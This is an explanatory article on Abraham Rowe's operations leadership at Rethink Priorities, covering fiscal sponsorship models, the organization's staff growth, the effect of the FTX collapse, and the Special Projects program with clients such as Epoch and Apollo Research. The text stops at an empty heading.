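# Abraham Rowe on Building Rethink Priorities' Operations and Its Special Projects Program

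## Rethink Priorities, Abraham Rowe's role, and how fiscal sponsorship works

Abraham Rowe is a nonprofit executive who ran operations at the think tank Rethink Priorities from 2020 to 2024. Operations covers an organization's non-research work: finance, hiring, personnel, legal compliance, communications and fundraising. During those years, the staff within Rethink Priorities' legal entity grew from about 10 to over 100. In 2022 the organization launched Special Projects, a program that gives new groups a legal home and an administrative staff. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, were both in the program in their early days. The program uses fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an existing charity takes in a project, extends its tax status to it, and handles its money, staff and compliance. Rethink Priorities itself started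 as a sponsored project.

### The founding of Rethink Priorities

Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in January 2018. Wildeford's surname was then Hurford, as On Think Tanks' *Rethink Priorities* confirms, and the early documents use that name. Rethink Charity hosted the new project alongside several others for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Wildeford had also co-founded Rethink Charity, so the project did not have to look for a sponsor.

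In *Announcing Rethink Priorities*, Hurford and Davis promised research on neglected causes, beginning with vaccines for the developing world and campaigns to change how companies treat animals. Davis worked full-time, while Hurford kept a job as a data scientist and could contribute roughly ten hours a week. They planned a six-month test phase and pledged to close the project if it had no discernible impact within a year. By the time of *Our plans for 2019*, Rethink Priorities had a team of ten and a budget of $447,000.

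Rethink Priorities now calls itself a "think-and-do tank" and works on animal welfare, global health and development, global catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. The founders were co-CEOs until Davis became sole CEO and Wildeford moved to AI projects, as Rethink Priorities announced.

### Rowe's career

Rowe came to operations from animal advocacy. He helped found Utility Farm and ran corporate campaigns at Mercy For Animals, according to the biography in his *Wild Animal Initiative is hiring an Executive Director*. In January 2019 Utility Farm merged with another group to form Wild Animal Initiative (2019), a charity for the welfare of animals in the wild. Rowe was its first executive director, and it named his successor that July. Rethink Priorities (2020) hired him as director of operations in May 2020, and he was later its chief operating officer (COO) until 2024. According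 to his forum profile, abrahamrowe, he then ran Good Structures, an operations consultancy, until 2025, and became director of operations at GovAI, a research organization on AI governance. GovAI's outdated *Abraham Rowe* still lists him in that job, but IAPS's *Abraham Rowe* lists it as a past post. It lists him as the current chief executive of Fairer Fields and as treasurer and director on the board of IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that Rethink Priorities sponsored. Fairer Fields is a Washington nonprofit that promotes farming technology and practices that are better for animals, according to its donation page, *Fairer Fields*.

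### What a sponsor has to lend

A new group most obviously lacks 501(c)(3) status, named after a section of the US tax code. A charity with this status generally pays no federal income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, it has to operate primarily for charitable purposes, keep its earnings away from insiders, avoid substantial lobbying and stay out of election campaigns, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721, the "Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026"* (2026).

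A group can apply for 501(c)(3) status on its own. Good Structures' *How to start a 501(c)3 nonprofit as quickly as possible*, which Rowe posted in November 2025, describes the steps. The founders incorporate in a state, adopt bylaws and a conflict-of-interest policy, and send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a form with a $600 fee, a three-year budget and a description of the work. Rowe estimates that approval normally takes eight to ten months. If a donor will withdraw a gift unless the group is approved by a set date, the group can ask the IRS to expedite its application. It might then go from an idea to an approved charity with staff on payroll in around 40 days. About 60% of the expedited requests Rowe has seen met the requested date.

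A group waiting for tax-exempt status can still open a bank account and pay staff, and the IRS backdates the status to the day of incorporation if the group secures it within 27 months. The wait is more of a problem for funding, because private foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts through which donors direct their giving) may find it harder to pay a group that doesn't have the status yet.

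Sponsorship avoids the application, and a project can sometimes start within days (Colvin, 2026, *Three decades of building fiscal sponsorship using established legal models*). Gregory Colvin, a lawyer, sorted fiscal sponsorship into six models in his book on the subject, and two of them account for most of the practice.

### A project inside the sponsor

In comprehensive sponsorship, or Model A, the project becomes a program of the sponsor and has no separate legal existence, even if it looks independent. Rethink Priorities' terms fit this model because it receives the grants, shares its tax-exempt status with the project, and hires the project's staff through its own US and UK entities.

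A funder who wants to support the project therefore makes the grant to the sponsor, which owns the money. Founders can easily overrate their protection, because a budget line with the project's name on it is only bookkeeping, as Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026) explains. But if donors gave on the understanding that the money would go to the project, that commitment binds the sponsor, and trust and contract law can stop it from spending the money on something else.

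The people who work on the project are generally the sponsor's employees, according to *The Models* on Colvin's website. The sponsor runs payroll, carries the insurance, signs the grant agreements and files the annual return, Form 990. It charges a fee, usually a percentage of the project's income. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors (NNFS) assigns the sponsor all legal and fiduciary responsibility for the project, including its employees. A serious lawsuit against one project could hurt the sponsor and every other project it sponsors, so sponsors have good reason to be cautious.

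Tax law gives them another. If a charity merely passes a gift along to a group that has no tax exemption, the IRS may treat the gift as if the donor had made it directly to that group, and the donor can lose the deduction. The test is whether the charity keeps "control and discretion" over the money. Rethink Priorities (2023) promises founders "autonomy and decision-making authority" but keeps fiduciary oversight for itself. That promise is compatible with the test as long as founders direct the work and Rethink Priorities makes the final decision on whether a payment is a proper use of charitable funds. Projects also have to follow its employment practices, including its policies on harassment and conflicts of interest. Other sponsors divide authority differently, and Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) advises founders to compare them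 on this before choosing.

How a project can leave its fiscal sponsor depends on their agreement. According to Nonprofit Brief, established sponsors normally let a project take its assets with it, but this is a contractual promise, since the project never owned them. Legally, the sponsor makes a grant to the organization taking over the project, which must be able to accept charitable money for the same purposes. Some funders must consent before unspent money moves, and someone has to assign or terminate every contract. If the sponsor goes bankrupt before the transfer, the project may have a legal claim but receive no money.

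Rethink Priorities was itself once a project of Rethink Charity. In July 2020, two months after hiring Rowe, it left and became a 501(c)(3) with its own board.

### Following a $500,000 grant

Suppose a foundation wants to give $500,000 to a new research group that Rethink Priorities has agreed to sponsor. The foundation makes the grant for the group's work to Rethink Priorities, and the money goes into Rethink Priorities' account.

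According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, the fee for new projects "typically" starts at 14% and varies with their needs, complexity and scale. Rethink Priorities does not state what the percentage applies to. If it applies to income, the usual base, the fee on the group's $500,000 grant is $70,000, which leaves $430,000 to spend. If it is instead a surcharge on spending, the fee comes to about $61,400 once the group has used up the whole grant.

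The rest of the figures are illustrative. The group's founder picks three researchers, each costing $110,000 a year with payroll taxes and benefits. Rethink Priorities signs the employment contracts and spends $330,000 on them over the year. Another $40,000 goes on travel, software and a workshop. The founder decides what to buy, and Rethink Priorities checks and pays the invoices. At the end of the year, $60,000 is left.

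The founder now wants to leave. A new corporation obtains 501(c)(3) status, appoints a board, opens a bank account and sets up payroll. If the foundation's terms require its consent, it agrees to the move. Rethink Priorities then grants the $60,000 to the new charity, the three researchers resign from Rethink Priorities and join the charity, and the charity takes over the software contracts. Rethink Priorities does not refund the $70,000, which has paid for a year of administration. Planning has to start well before the founder gives notice, because the researchers may face a gap in pay or health insurance if the paperwork is left until the last month.

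### A project that receives grants from the sponsor

Model C, the pre-approved grant relationship, would route the same $500,000 differently. The research group is a separate legal entity without 501(c)(3) status, and Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* describes the sponsor as its grantmaker. The sponsor's board first approves the group as a recipient whose work furthers the sponsor's purposes. The two sign a grant agreement, and funders learn in writing that the sponsor has discretion over their money. The sponsor owns the funds until it pays out the grant. The group then owns them, subject to the grant's terms, and must report to the sponsor on how it spent them.

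The three researchers would then work for the group itself, which would have to run its own payroll and sign its own contracts. This takes more work at the start but less at the end, because the group already employs the staff and holds the contracts when the sponsorship stops. Sponsors may also charge less for this arrangement. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* sets the fee for projects joining after June 2026 at 15% of revenue under Model A and 10% under Model C, which on this grant would be $75,000 and $50,000. Rethink Priorities' starting rate is close to what at least one other sponsor charges for comprehensive (Model A) sponsorship.

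The tax code defines neither model, though some people in Washington want to change that. Bloomberg Government's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* reported that a Treasury attorney-adviser told a conference in May 2026 that the IRS would define fiscal sponsorship for the first time. In Congress, H.R. 9721 would make charities report the parties, sums, activities and dates of each sponsorship. It would also put a 20% tax on money that passes through a charity to a named recipient without tax exemption if the charity fails to exercise discretion and control. The House Ways and Means Committee voted 23 to 15 on July 22 to send the bill to the full House, according to its *Votes of the Committee* (2026). Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026) says supporters worry about bad actors hiding behind undisclosed arrangements, while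 nonprofit leaders want the bill withdrawn and clarified. Colvin opposes any legal definition of fiscal sponsorship, arguing that each model already rests on settled law.

### When sponsorship pays, and when it stops

A member of the Special Projects staff has written a guide, in a personal capacity, for founders weighing this choice. The author discloses working for a team that sells sponsorship and so probably favors it somewhat, but is frank about its drawbacks.

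The case for fiscal sponsorship is strongest for new groups. They must make decisions about registration, accounts, expense systems and personnel policies when they have the fewest people to make them. A sponsor already has working systems, though they may not be the ones the founders would have picked. The author suggests that founders may prefer decent, ready-made systems in the early days, even if a clumsy expense platform causes some frustration.

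Small groups benefit instead from part-time access to specialists. The guide gives the example of an organization that needs 2,000 hours of operations work a year, about one full-time job, split among compliance, finance, human resources and recruiting. Few people are good at all four, and they are expensive to hire. Four specialists working 500 hours each would probably do the work better, and perhaps in 5 to 15% fewer hours, a figure the author labels speculative. The advantage shrinks once an organization needs more than several full-time operations staff, because it can then hire the specialists itself. A group that already has its own legal entity and tax status may gain little from sponsorship, though it might still buy the administrative help separately.

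Fiscal sponsorship costs money and can slow down a group's spending, hiring and travel. The guide puts typical sponsorship fees at 6 to 10% of income, with operations support charged on top, so Rethink Priorities' 14% seems to cover both. One reader replied that a US group expecting $50,000 or less can avoid a sponsor's fee by incorporating and filing a short IRS form. If so, sponsorship can be poor value for the very smallest groups as well as for large ones.

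With the salary assumed above, a 14% fee equals the cost of one employee when a project's income is about $786,000 a year. At that income, cost alone doesn't justify leaving the sponsor, since one employee would not replace a team of specialists and a legal entity. At $3 million, the fee would be $420,000, or the cost of nearly four employees, and a founder would have reason to question the sponsor's value unless it had lowered its rate for a project of that size. Rowe's 40-day route also weakens the argument that sponsorship saves time, at least for groups with a cooperative donor, though they would still have to handle the bookkeeping and hiring that follow. Rowe had a commercial interest here, because Good Structures sold both setting up new entities and running their back offices.

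Rethink Charity's staff and board decided in 2022 to wind down its sponsorship program during a wider restructuring. Rethink Charity explained that the market had changed since 2020 and that other sponsors could now do the job as well or better "for a comparable cost." It named EV Operations, Players Philanthropy Fund and its own former project, Rethink Priorities, as alternatives. The claim about cost seems inconsistent with Rethink Priorities' present rate. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity* lists Rethink Charity's fee as 7% of the first $200,000 and 3.5% of the next $800,000, which comes to $24,500 on a $500,000 grant, about a third of the $70,000 in the example. Rethink Priorities may have charged less in 2022, and it offers more services. Rethink Charity listed bookkeeping, payroll, bill paying, personnel management and organizational development, while Rethink Priorities also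 runs hiring rounds, helps staff apply for visas and plans events.

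## Building operations ahead of growth, 2020 to 2023

At the end of 2020, Rowe's first year in the job, the equivalent of three full-time staff did all of Rethink Priorities' operations work. Three years later, the operations and communications staff outnumbered the whole organization of 2020. In November 2021, Rowe explained how he had prepared for growth in response to questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Rethink Priorities invited the questions on November 15, and staff began answering on November 19.

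### Hiring before the work arrives

One reader recalled that a couple of years earlier, people in EA had blamed shortages of operations staff and managers for the difficulty of turning money into useful work, and asked how Rethink Priorities had hired so many people so quickly. Rowe largely credited timing. He tried to hire operations staff while things were calm, a few months before growth, rather than waiting until the existing staff had too much to do. The new staff could then have systems ready when the researchers arrived. The drawback is that the organization pays salaries early and has more administrators than it needs if the growth never comes.

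Rowe also used a large internship program to test the organization's processes before its staff grew. He said the program doubled the organization's size for three months and exposed problems in those processes. He may have overstated the increase. Rethink Priorities (2021) counted 11 interns and fellows that year, while its regular staff grew from 16 to 28, so the program probably increased headcount by about 40 to 70 percent, unless Rowe was including other temporary workers.

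Researchers supervised the interns one-to-one, which let the researchers find out whether they liked managing and get better at it. A colleague of Rowe's, partly guessing, thought this was one of the main reasons for the program. Rowe offered basic management training to any staff who wanted it. The organization took on 13 more fellows in 2022, and Rethink Priorities (2022) again listed management practice for permanent staff among the program's goals.

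Rowe kept operations somewhat separate from research. Wildeford said that he and Davis could spend nearly all their time on the quality of the research because Rowe could handle operations fully. Davis took animals and global health, while Wildeford took surveys, research on the EA movement, and longtermism (work on the long-term future).

Researchers seem to have noticed the benefit of the operations work. In a 2022 post, *Rethink Priorities' Operations team is expanding*, Rowe (posting as abrahamrowe) reported that many of them spent well below 1% of their time on administration, or less than 25 minutes of a 40-hour week. He also said that nobody had ever quit the operations team, and that staff had given the organization top marks as a place to work in every anonymous survey. He had reason to choose flattering facts in a job advertisement, but the claim of low turnover is plausible because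 Rethink Priorities had 28 staff in November 2021, hired 32 people in 2022 and finished that year with 58, two fewer than if everyone had stayed.

The same advertisement offered a job studying the organization itself. Rowe had found that published research on hiring usually covered broad classes such as "knowledge work," but he wanted to know how to hire researchers for EA topics. He hoped Rethink Priorities was now recruiting often enough to learn from its own results. The organization filled the job that year with an organizational psychologist who had advised US federal agencies on personnel.

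### Money and managers were scarcer than operations staff

In the 2021 thread, Rowe said that funding limited growth the most, and that management capacity was the main limit involving people. He had no trouble finding operations staff. A recent hiring round had drawn about 200 applications, of which about 150 looked qualified on paper, and he guessed that at least 80% of finalists knew something about EA. He wondered whether the shortage of operations staff had been worse around 2018, or whether Rethink Priorities advertised more widely than other groups.

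The pay may have helped too. Operations staff earned the same as researchers with equivalent titles, and the junior operations jobs advertised in March 2022 paid $72,000 to $81,000 and were open to remote workers in most countries. A good application is only weak evidence that someone will do the job well, but the numbers are consistent with Rowe's later view that operations staff are relatively easy to hire.

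Rowe described the downsides of growth as mild. Teams had become a little more isolated, and people were less sure what their colleagues were working on. He attributed this more to the organization's size than to the speed of hiring, and said the organization was taking steps to counter it.

### Counting the staff

Rowe and Rethink Priorities published many staff counts, which seem inconsistent because they include different groups of people. Rowe's hiring post put the staff at around 15 at the beginning of 2021 and around 40 in March 2022. Rethink Priorities had reported 16 people at the end of 2020, which agrees with his first figure. He expected over 60 by the end of 2022, close to the 58 permanent staff that Rethink Priorities (2022) reported. *Rethink Priorities' 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* (kierangreig, 2023) gives the count for the following year.

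| Date | Permanent staff | FTE | Operations FTE | Operations share of FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| November 2021 | 28 | 24.75 | 5 | 20% |
| End of 2022 | 58 | 55 | 11.5 | 21% |
| End of 2023 | 72 | about 70 | 19 | 27% |

The operations figures for 2022 and 2023 include communications staff but exclude the Special Projects team, which had 3 FTE in 2022 and 5 in 2023.

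Rowe's later figure of "over 100" is broader because it counts everyone within the organization's legal entity. In mid-2023 the co-founders counted 70 core staff, 25 people employed on sponsored projects and 30 contractors. That makes 95 without the contractors, and five more core staff were about to join. Rowe's total must therefore include either some of the contractors or some later hires. It is a fair measure of how many people his team had to pay and support, but Rethink Priorities' own research staff was much smaller, at about 47 FTE in late 2023.

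In July 2023 Rethink Priorities wrote that it had "roughly tripled in size" during 2022, which is probably a mistake. By its own counts, it about doubled that year and more than tripled over two years.

The table only modestly supports the idea that operations hiring ran ahead of growth. Operations made up a slightly smaller share of the staff in November 2021, just before the largest expansion, than a year earlier. However, annual counts are a crude test, because an administrator hired in January to prepare for researchers arriving in June appears in the same year's total as the researchers. The counts do show that operations kept pace while the organization quadrupled its FTE.

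### What a year of work cost

A reader of the July 18, 2023 post asked how much money and labor had gone into Rethink Priorities' first five years. Rowe replied in a comment that the organization had spent about $13,976,000 in its lifetime. Staff had worked 95 to 100 FTE-years, and outside collaborators it funded had worked another 55 to 60, for a total of 150 to 160.

The organization's total spending, including salaries, benefits, software, travel and administration, came to about $87,000 to $93,000 per FTE-year of labor. Dividing by staff time alone would give $140,000 to $147,000, but that overstates the cost of an employee because some of the money went to collaborators.

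Rowe gave no cutoff date for the total. The organization's published figures for 2020, 2021 and 2022 add up to about $10.35 million, which leaves about $3.6 million for 2018, 2019 and the first part of 2023. Even if all of that belonged to 2023, it would cover less than four months of that year's spending. The total may stop in the spring, or it may exclude sponsored projects, which the published figure for 2022 includes.

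The average also obscures a rise in costs. In 2023 Rethink Priorities spent about $11.4 million on its own work with about 70 FTE permanent staff, or $163,000 per FTE, although that money also paid for close to 30 contractors. These figures don't separate out operations, so they can't show whether Rowe's team was cheap or expensive for what it did.

### Rowe's skill or a method others could copy

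People in the 2021 thread disagreed about why the growth had gone well. One commenter, citing private conversations with senior staff and former colleagues, credited Rowe, who was said to be "unusually good." The commenter added that skilled people may not notice the effect of their own skill, and that a well-run department attracts other capable people. Rowe thanked the commenter but attributed most of the success to careful planning, a strong team and the separation of operations from research. He also credited the co-founders' ability to find useful research that nobody had done.

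A colleague thought most of this was "pretty replicable" because Rethink Priorities had wanted to grow, thought ahead about what would break, and followed standard advice on running an organization. Other groups might not have grown as fast because their purpose did not require it, or because their leaders preferred research to management. The colleague also conceded that people who are good at something tend to underestimate its difficulty. Wildeford was more inclined to credit the people involved, since he, Davis and Rowe could each have founded and run an organization, and all three were working on the same one.

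These explanations all fit the facts, but so does a simpler one, that Rethink Priorities had much more money to hire with. It spent about $750,000 in 2020, $2.1 million in 2021 and $7.5 million in 2022, years when much more money was available in EA. An organization with ten times the budget can hire many more people even if its head of operations is merely competent. Good administration may have helped win the grants, but nobody in the thread offered evidence of how much.

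Rethink Priorities, a remote research group in EA, went from 16 people to 58 in two years, and Rowe reported no major operational problems in the first 15 months of that period. This shows that such growth is possible, but one case can't show how much of it was due to Rowe, the method or the money. To judge that, one would want to see other groups try the same methods without him, and they would need a fuller description to work from. When a reader asked Rowe for a longer article on how Rethink Priorities ran operations, he thought it could be useful but made no promises about when he would write it. No post with that subject in its title appears on his forum profile through November 2025.

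### The collapse of FTX

Rethink Priorities' funding soon became less certain. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had become a major funder of EA through its Future Fund, which Rethink Priorities (2022) listed among its donors in a midyear update. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's team resigned on November 10 over possible "deception or dishonesty."

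On November 23, Rowe, Wildeford and Davis (2022) wrote in *Rethink Priorities' Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* that the organization was financially and legally stable and planned no layoffs or pay cuts. But the General Longtermism, Surveys and Special Projects teams had based their strategies partly on FTX money, and the leadership mostly paused further hiring for them, though a Special Projects hiring round already under way would continue. Lawyers were looking into clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's estate demands the return of past payments, and Rowe was the contact for other groups with the same concern.

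The leaders had made some preparations. They already treated promised cryptocurrency donations as less reliable than other pledges, and in August they had simulated losing FTX's support. They said they had no inside information and chose that scenario because the funding was large and cryptocurrency ventures often fail. In hindsight, they thought they should have shared their risk assessments with others in EA.

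One reader found it remarkable that a group like Rethink Priorities ran crisis exercises. Another, Habryka, objected to the leaders' condemnation of "any potential fraud" at FTX, arguing that nobody yet knew enough about what had happened to condemn it so sweepingly. Others replied that a public statement cannot include every qualification.

The simulation may have made the response quicker, but Rethink Priorities was still exposed because it had built ahead of growth. It had expanded its General Longtermism team from one person to seven, initially in large part to work with the Future Fund on projects that might each spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The organization's reserves kept it out of immediate danger, but it had to delay some of its most promising new projects. A year later, Rethink Priorities (2023) appealed for donations, warning that much of what it had built in recent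 years was at risk.

Rowe had private doubts well before FTX's collapse. In August 2024 he wrote in *abrahamrowe's Quick takes*, a page of short posts he had started in 2021, that he had considered leaving both Rethink Priorities and EA in April 2022, a month after he advertised jobs supporting the organization's new longtermist projects. He had drafted but never published a post about what he believed was probably illegal election manipulation within EA, and in 2024 he still did not know whether he had been right. He called the collapse "obviously awful" but also felt some relief, because the period of heavy FTX funding had troubled him. This is a later recollection, and it shows how little of the strain on a senior manager may appear in an organization's public updates.

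### The five-year review

Two days after the FTX statement, Rethink Priorities published estimates of what might force it to pause its growth. It put the chance of a shortage of operations capacity at about 2% if it stayed the same size, 4% if it grew by 25% in 2023, and 8% if it more than doubled over two years.

In mid-2023, when Rethink Priorities had 70 core staff, Wildeford and Davis wrote in *Five Years of Rethink Priorities* that operations capacity was "a key constraint right now." The organization was adding two people and improving its systems, and they expected the problem to ease by September. That forecast looks overconfident, though it was not strictly wrong, since a key constraint does not necessarily halt growth. It also left out hiring for sponsored projects, which by then employed 25 people who needed administrative support. From the end of 2022 to the end of 2023, operations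 and communications grew by about 65% and research by about 16%. Rowe had tried to build operations ahead of growth, but some of that hiring was catching up with it.

The co-founders now had more people who wanted to manage, and seemed likely to be good at it, than staff for them to supervise. They thought they could absorb a dozen new hires, although many of the managers would be inexperienced. The internships, the training and the shortage of money, which the co-founders ranked as their biggest bottleneck, may all have contributed to this surplus of managers.

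They also listed projects that had failed. PriorityWiki, begun in 2018, depended on coordinating many volunteers, which the organization was poorly placed to do. Rethink Grants, a 2019 collaboration with Rethink Charity, produced a detailed public assessment of a single group, but there was little or no demand for the assessment. A series on health economics, begun in 2020, stopped when the only employee with the necessary expertise left.

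The co-founders thought their biggest early mistake was starting research without planning who would use it and how to reach them. They had also put too few resources into measuring their impact. They had made some changes to project management before the 2022 expansion but wished they had invested more in it first. Staff surveys still showed high morale in 2023, though it had fallen somewhat since the organization grew.

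## The Special Projects program from 2022

Rowe's March 2022 hiring post for Rethink Priorities advertised for more operations staff and set out the plan for Special Projects. The organization wanted to take on mostly longtermist work beyond its own research, and expected to sponsor, incubate or otherwise host several projects over the next few years.

### The plan of March 2022

The most ambitious part was a "megaproject" initiative. Rethink Priorities planned to start work soon on one to three very large longtermist projects. Rowe expected them to grow quickly and thought their success depended on early operational support.

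The new team would also support research groups outside Rethink Priorities. Rowe thought many of them were promising but would lose time if they had to learn operations themselves. Inside the organization, the AI governance and strategy team needed more help than most. It was growing fast, planned to run hiring rounds and temporary fellowships twice a year, and had fairly strict rules on information security. A smaller task was to scout for talent and grant opportunities, because the staff and collaborators who advised grantmakers were short of time.

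Rowe gave two reasons for staffing the program separately from the existing operations team. That team had to keep Rethink Priorities running day to day, and the new projects needed people who shared their aims and could handle unfamiliar problems. Program staff could also leave with a project when it became independent, so the program would also train operations staff for new groups.

The program made little progress on megaprojects. In September 2022 it was still inviting proposals for them, including for civilizational refuges, shelters meant to help people survive a global catastrophe. FTX collapsed two months later, and nothing on that scale appears in the program's later project lists. Expected spending across all its sponsored projects in 2025 was about $7.7 million. Support for outside groups, a secondary part of Rowe's plan, became the program's main work.

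### How the program worked

The program started in July 2022, and Rethink Priorities (2022) announced it on September 21. Carolyn Footitt led it as acting director, with María De la Lama and Cristina Schmidt Ibáñez as associates. In a hiring post that autumn, Rethink Priorities described an associate's job as looking after two to four projects and connecting them with the core operations team.

The announcement distinguished incubated projects from sponsored ones. Rethink Priorities started incubated projects to advance its own mission, and its researchers worked on them with the Special Projects team. When incubation ended, a project would close or become independent. The first group included an AI strategy retreat, a platform for evaluating research (Unjournal), a career advice service (EA Pathfinder) and Condor Camp, which brought 13 Brazilian university students to its first retreat that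 summer.

Outside founders paid a fee and ran their own sponsored projects, subject to Rethink Priorities' control of the money. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) treats a sponsored project as one of the organization's own programs if the organization has "variance power," the accounting term for that control. The project's income and spending then appear in the organization's accounts. Founders relied on Rethink Priorities' promise not to use this power to overrule them.

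According to a late 2023 call for applications from Rethink Priorities, each sponsored project had a dedicated contact on the team. If Rethink Priorities could not employ someone through its American or British entities, it could use an employer of record, a company that legally employs people on another organization's behalf. The team also managed budgets, trained managers, and wrote newsletters and business plans. The team would review grant applications, but founders had to write them and speak to funders themselves. Applicants needed to have or expect funding, since the program did not pay for their work.

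This was more than sponsors usually offer. De la Lama wrote on the EA Forum that, outside EA, fiscal sponsorship is more often just a way for a project to accept tax-exempt donations.

### Epoch

Epoch, now called Epoch AI, was the program's first sponsored project and is the best documented. It collects data on what AI systems can do and on what drives AI progress, such as computing power, hardware and investment. It also models how AI might affect the economy. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the organization grew out of a group of volunteers who began compiling data on hundreds of machine learning models in 2021.

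The volunteers founded Epoch AI in April 2022, and *Announcing Epoch* named Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave Epoch $1.96 million that June. By its first annual report, Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees, and called the Special Projects team "a core part of our success."

Wildeford wrote in a forum comment that the program had received Epoch's money, legally employed Epoch's staff and done the administrative work for its hiring round, which let Epoch start growing at once. He said he knew this had saved Epoch hundreds of hours of work. He was also "pretty sure" it had saved at least a year of waiting, because Epoch did not have to find a head of operations and file its own paperwork first.

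In a testimonial that Rethink Priorities published, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave a similar figure, saying that the team had freed "hundreds of hours" and that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring rounds without it. Hundreds of hours is less than half a year of full-time work for one person, which is plausible for an organization that hired a dozen people, and valuable if the director would otherwise have worked those hours.

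The claim that Epoch saved a year is harder to support, and Sevilla's testimonial does not mention it. Epoch could have hired staff, including an operations manager, while its application for tax-exempt status was pending, and Rowe later estimated that this wait is normally under a year. Wildeford's figure is reasonable if Epoch would have taken these steps one after another, but a well-organized founder with a patient funder might have lost much less time.

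Epoch stayed with Rethink Priorities for nearly three years, during which Open Philanthropy gave it about $13.2 million, according to the grants listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*. At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities still held $1.36 million for it. Epoch left in early 2025 and became an independent 501(c)(3) (Epoch AI, 2026). De la Lama sits on its four-person board, so one of the program's first associates stayed involved with a project after it left, much as Rowe had predicted.

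The new charity ended 2025 with 21 full-time staff, having spent $5 million and raised $10.3 million. A 14% fee on that spending would be $700,000, though Epoch may have had a lower rate, and it did not give cost as a reason for leaving in its report. Independence did not hurt its fundraising, since Coefficient Giving awarded it another $22.7 million in October 2026.

### Apollo Research, ERA and QURI

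Apollo Research started in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. Chris Akin, its chief operating officer, said the program had let Apollo launch "far more quickly" than it could have alone. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It expected demand for its safety research and testing to grow beyond what a nonprofit could easily serve, and it had raised money from investors to build monitoring tools for AI agents.

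Apollo's exit was more complicated than Epoch's because a charity cannot simply give its assets to a company with private shareholders. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take, then bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Apollo had not settled the details of the nonprofit's future but said the remaining money would go to the nonprofit's mission, for example to help build the field of AI evaluations.

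The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) ran an eight-week summer fellowship in Cambridge for people starting research on threats to humanity's survival. Its founder, Nandini Shiralkar, said the sponsorship freed the team to hold 34 fellowship events and meet every fellow weekly. By early 2024 ERA was an independent nonprofit. It now focuses on AI and is advertising a ten-week fellowship for January to March 2027.

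The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which builds software for forecasting and for reasoning about uncertain quantities, was already established when it joined the program. Its director, Ozzie Gooen, said that he did not want to hire anyone for operations, even part-time, and that if QURI's contact at Rethink Priorities left, the sponsor would have to find a replacement. QURI was still in the program in late 2025, when Davis reported that it had launched two AI tools that year, one for building probabilistic models and one for criticizing drafts.

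One of the few examples of Rowe's own part in this work also comes from QURI. De la Lama credited him with noticing that a lottery suggested for distributing prizes would be illegal in the United States, where a scheme that combines an entry cost, chance and a prize generally needs a license. QURI did not use the lottery.

### What the program delivered

In its tax filing for 2023, Rethink Priorities reported the program's results since July 2022. The program had received 71 expressions of interest in sponsorship and supported 12 projects, which had $5.1 million in direct costs in 2023. It had also onboarded 71 staff for those projects, 42 of whom it had recruited. Rethink Priorities has since published totals through the end of 2025.

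| Since July 2022 | By end of 2023 | By end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | 71 | 195 |
| Projects supported | 12 | 15 |
| Hiring rounds completed | 7 | 16 |
| Project staff onboarded | 71 | 114 |
| Of these, recruited by the team | 42 | 42 |
| Visa applications | 20 | 32 |
| In-person events | 8 | 20 |
| Event attendees | 219 | 500 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. An early 2024 page from Rethink Priorities listed 66 expressions of interest and 11 projects for the same period as the filing, and gave the $5.1 million as the total since 2022. Later accounts fit the filing slightly better. Adding the program's spending forecasts for 2024 and 2025 to the $5.1 million gives about $19.2 million, while the reported total through 2025 is $19.7 million. The difference could be spending in 2022, but it could also be an error in the forecasts.

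The figure for how many staff the team recruited is almost certainly out of date, because it has not changed since 2023 even though the team has completed nine more hiring rounds. Aishwarya Saxena, co-director of the Vista Institute for AI Policy, a later client, also credited the team with hiring the institute's director of program strategy.

These totals show that the team did a lot of administrative work for a small number of groups, but not how much those groups achieved or what they would have done without a sponsor. Someone would still have hired many of the 114 staff if Rethink Priorities had turned the projects away.

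The testimonials address that question more directly, but Rethink Priorities chose which clients to quote. The testimonial with the largest claim appears in *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*. Sarah Pomeranz, chief executive of Consultants for Impact, which helps consultants move into higher-impact careers, attributed nearly 90% of the group's impact over the previous year to her working on it full-time and its ability to expand the team. She said the sponsorship had made both possible. That would be a very large effect for an administrative service, and crediting it to the sponsorship assumes that the group could not have found another sponsor or hired an administrator.

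Owain Evans of Truthful AI, which studies deception in language models, was more guarded. His group came from another sponsor, and he said that without Rethink Priorities it would probably have spent considerable time on setup or on finding a suitable replacement, if it could find one at all. The program also allowed him to keep his visa. Sponsorship may be hardest to replace for founders who need a visa to stay in the country, since they must have an eligible employer from the start.

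### The dispute over sharing one legal entity

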